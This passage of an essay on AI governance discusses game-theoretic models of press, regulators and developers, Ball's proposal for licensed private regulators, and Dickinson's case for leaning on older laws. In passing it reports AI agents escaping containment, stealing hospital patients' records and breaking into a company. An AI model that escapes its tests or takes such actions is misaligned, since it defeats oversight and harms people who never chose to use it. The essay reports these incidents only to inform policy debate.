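Suppose a commentator gains b in reputation from correct advice and loses 1 from incorrect advice, and that guesses are wrong half the time. An investigation that costs 0.5 is then worthwhile for any positive b, but one that costs 5 is worthwhile only if b is more than 9. Whether the press can do a regulator's job therefore depends on the cost of finding out what a developer is doing, and developers can raise that cost by keeping their tests secret.

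In another version, the commentators investigate the regulators instead, and users trust a product only if its regulator is doing proper checks. Safe development and active regulation can then both last, but only if regulators gain more from public adoption of AI than their checks cost them, and the penalty for an unsafe product is greater than the cost of making it safe.

Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles. In both versions, the simulated regulators mostly chose not to regulate. This is poor evidence about real officials, because the researchers instructed each player to maximise its own numerical rewards.

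In the model, a commentator who pays for an investigation always discovers the truth, and the public never loses interest. Developers don't lobby the regulator or threaten the commentator with a lawsuit. Only users can be harmed, and they can protect themselves by refusing the product, but in practice a hospital patient whose records an AI agent steals may never have used the agent. In one version of the model regulators relax, whereas in 2026 press coverage of escaped agents was followed by more official activity in Brussels and California. This may be because reporters revealed incidents that had already happened, which gave regulators work to do, while in the model the threat of exposure prevents the unsafe conduct.

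### Private regulators

Ball argues that giving a regulator power over AI may be unwise because regulators tend to serve the industry, but he worries more about other industries than about AI developers. He thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. But AI may threaten the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, and they could ask a central regulator to slow it down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review its output. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to an agency that is supposed to be technical.

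Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit the developer every year. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits by people harmed when someone else misused its model. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and its private regulator could also withdraw the protection if the developer broke the standards. Ball expects the private bodies to adopt new technology faster than a government agency and to compete on cost and methods. They could also raise money from philanthropists when Congress wouldn't provide it.

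As with California's SB 813, developers could look for a lenient private regulator. To guard against this, Ball would require each private body to show that it is independent of the industry, and would let the commission revoke the licence of any that ignores violations. But the commission would need experts to notice those violations, and an underfunded commission might not be able to hire enough of them. Overseeing a few private bodies might still take fewer people than overseeing every developer.

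The legal protection would not cover everything either. Ball accepts that a company should probably be liable if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people, so a developer in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face break-in could still face a lawsuit. But people harmed by a customer's misuse would lose a legal remedy. They might accept that in exchange for better prevention, but only if the audits worked.

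How private regulators are paid strongly affects how thorough they are. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which every AI company must hire a private regulator. Each regulator decides whether to pay for good detection methods, and the companies see its choice before deciding how safe to be. In this model, rewarding regulators for each violation they catch undermines the market. Companies behave safely when their regulator is thorough, so the regulator catches nobody, earns no reward and has no reason to stay thorough.

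Bova and colleagues recommend paying private regulators unless they miss unsafe conduct they should have found. Auditors in Gujarat's reformed system were paid similarly, with a fixed fee and extra pay for accuracy. In Bova and colleagues' model, a well-designed market for private regulators reduces risk with less overregulation than direct government control when nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. But the market works only if a vigilant government finds what the private regulators missed, and the model assumes that companies can't opt out. Ball's scheme is voluntary, so the least careful developers could stay outside it.

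### Leaving AI to older laws

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson goes further and argues for mostly doing without special AI laws. He would rely on general laws against fraud, negligence and other harms, and let judges adapt them to new cases. He argues that large technology companies will shape any new rules to suit themselves, often by presenting their own practices as the standard that smaller rivals must meet. He also thinks legislators know too little to write good rules. After a century of research, he points out, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people, so lawmakers are unlikely to guess correctly about AI, and a guess is hard to remove once it is law.

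California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives him some support, because it relies mainly on older laws. But those laws became useful only after the agents attacked a company that could identify the attackers. They do little for people whose risk has risen only slightly, who would have the same trouble proving an injury as the plaintiffs in citizen suits.

Ball shares Dickinson's distrust of a central regulator but doubts that lawsuits are a good substitute. He reports estimates that only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Lawyers also tend to sue the richest company involved, whether or not it was most at fault. Judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would set the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time.

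Dickinson's warning about freezing a guess into law applies best to rules that tell companies how to build their products, such as the 1977 scrubber requirement for American power plants. SB 53 is unlikely to lock in the wrong technology, because developers write their own safety plans.
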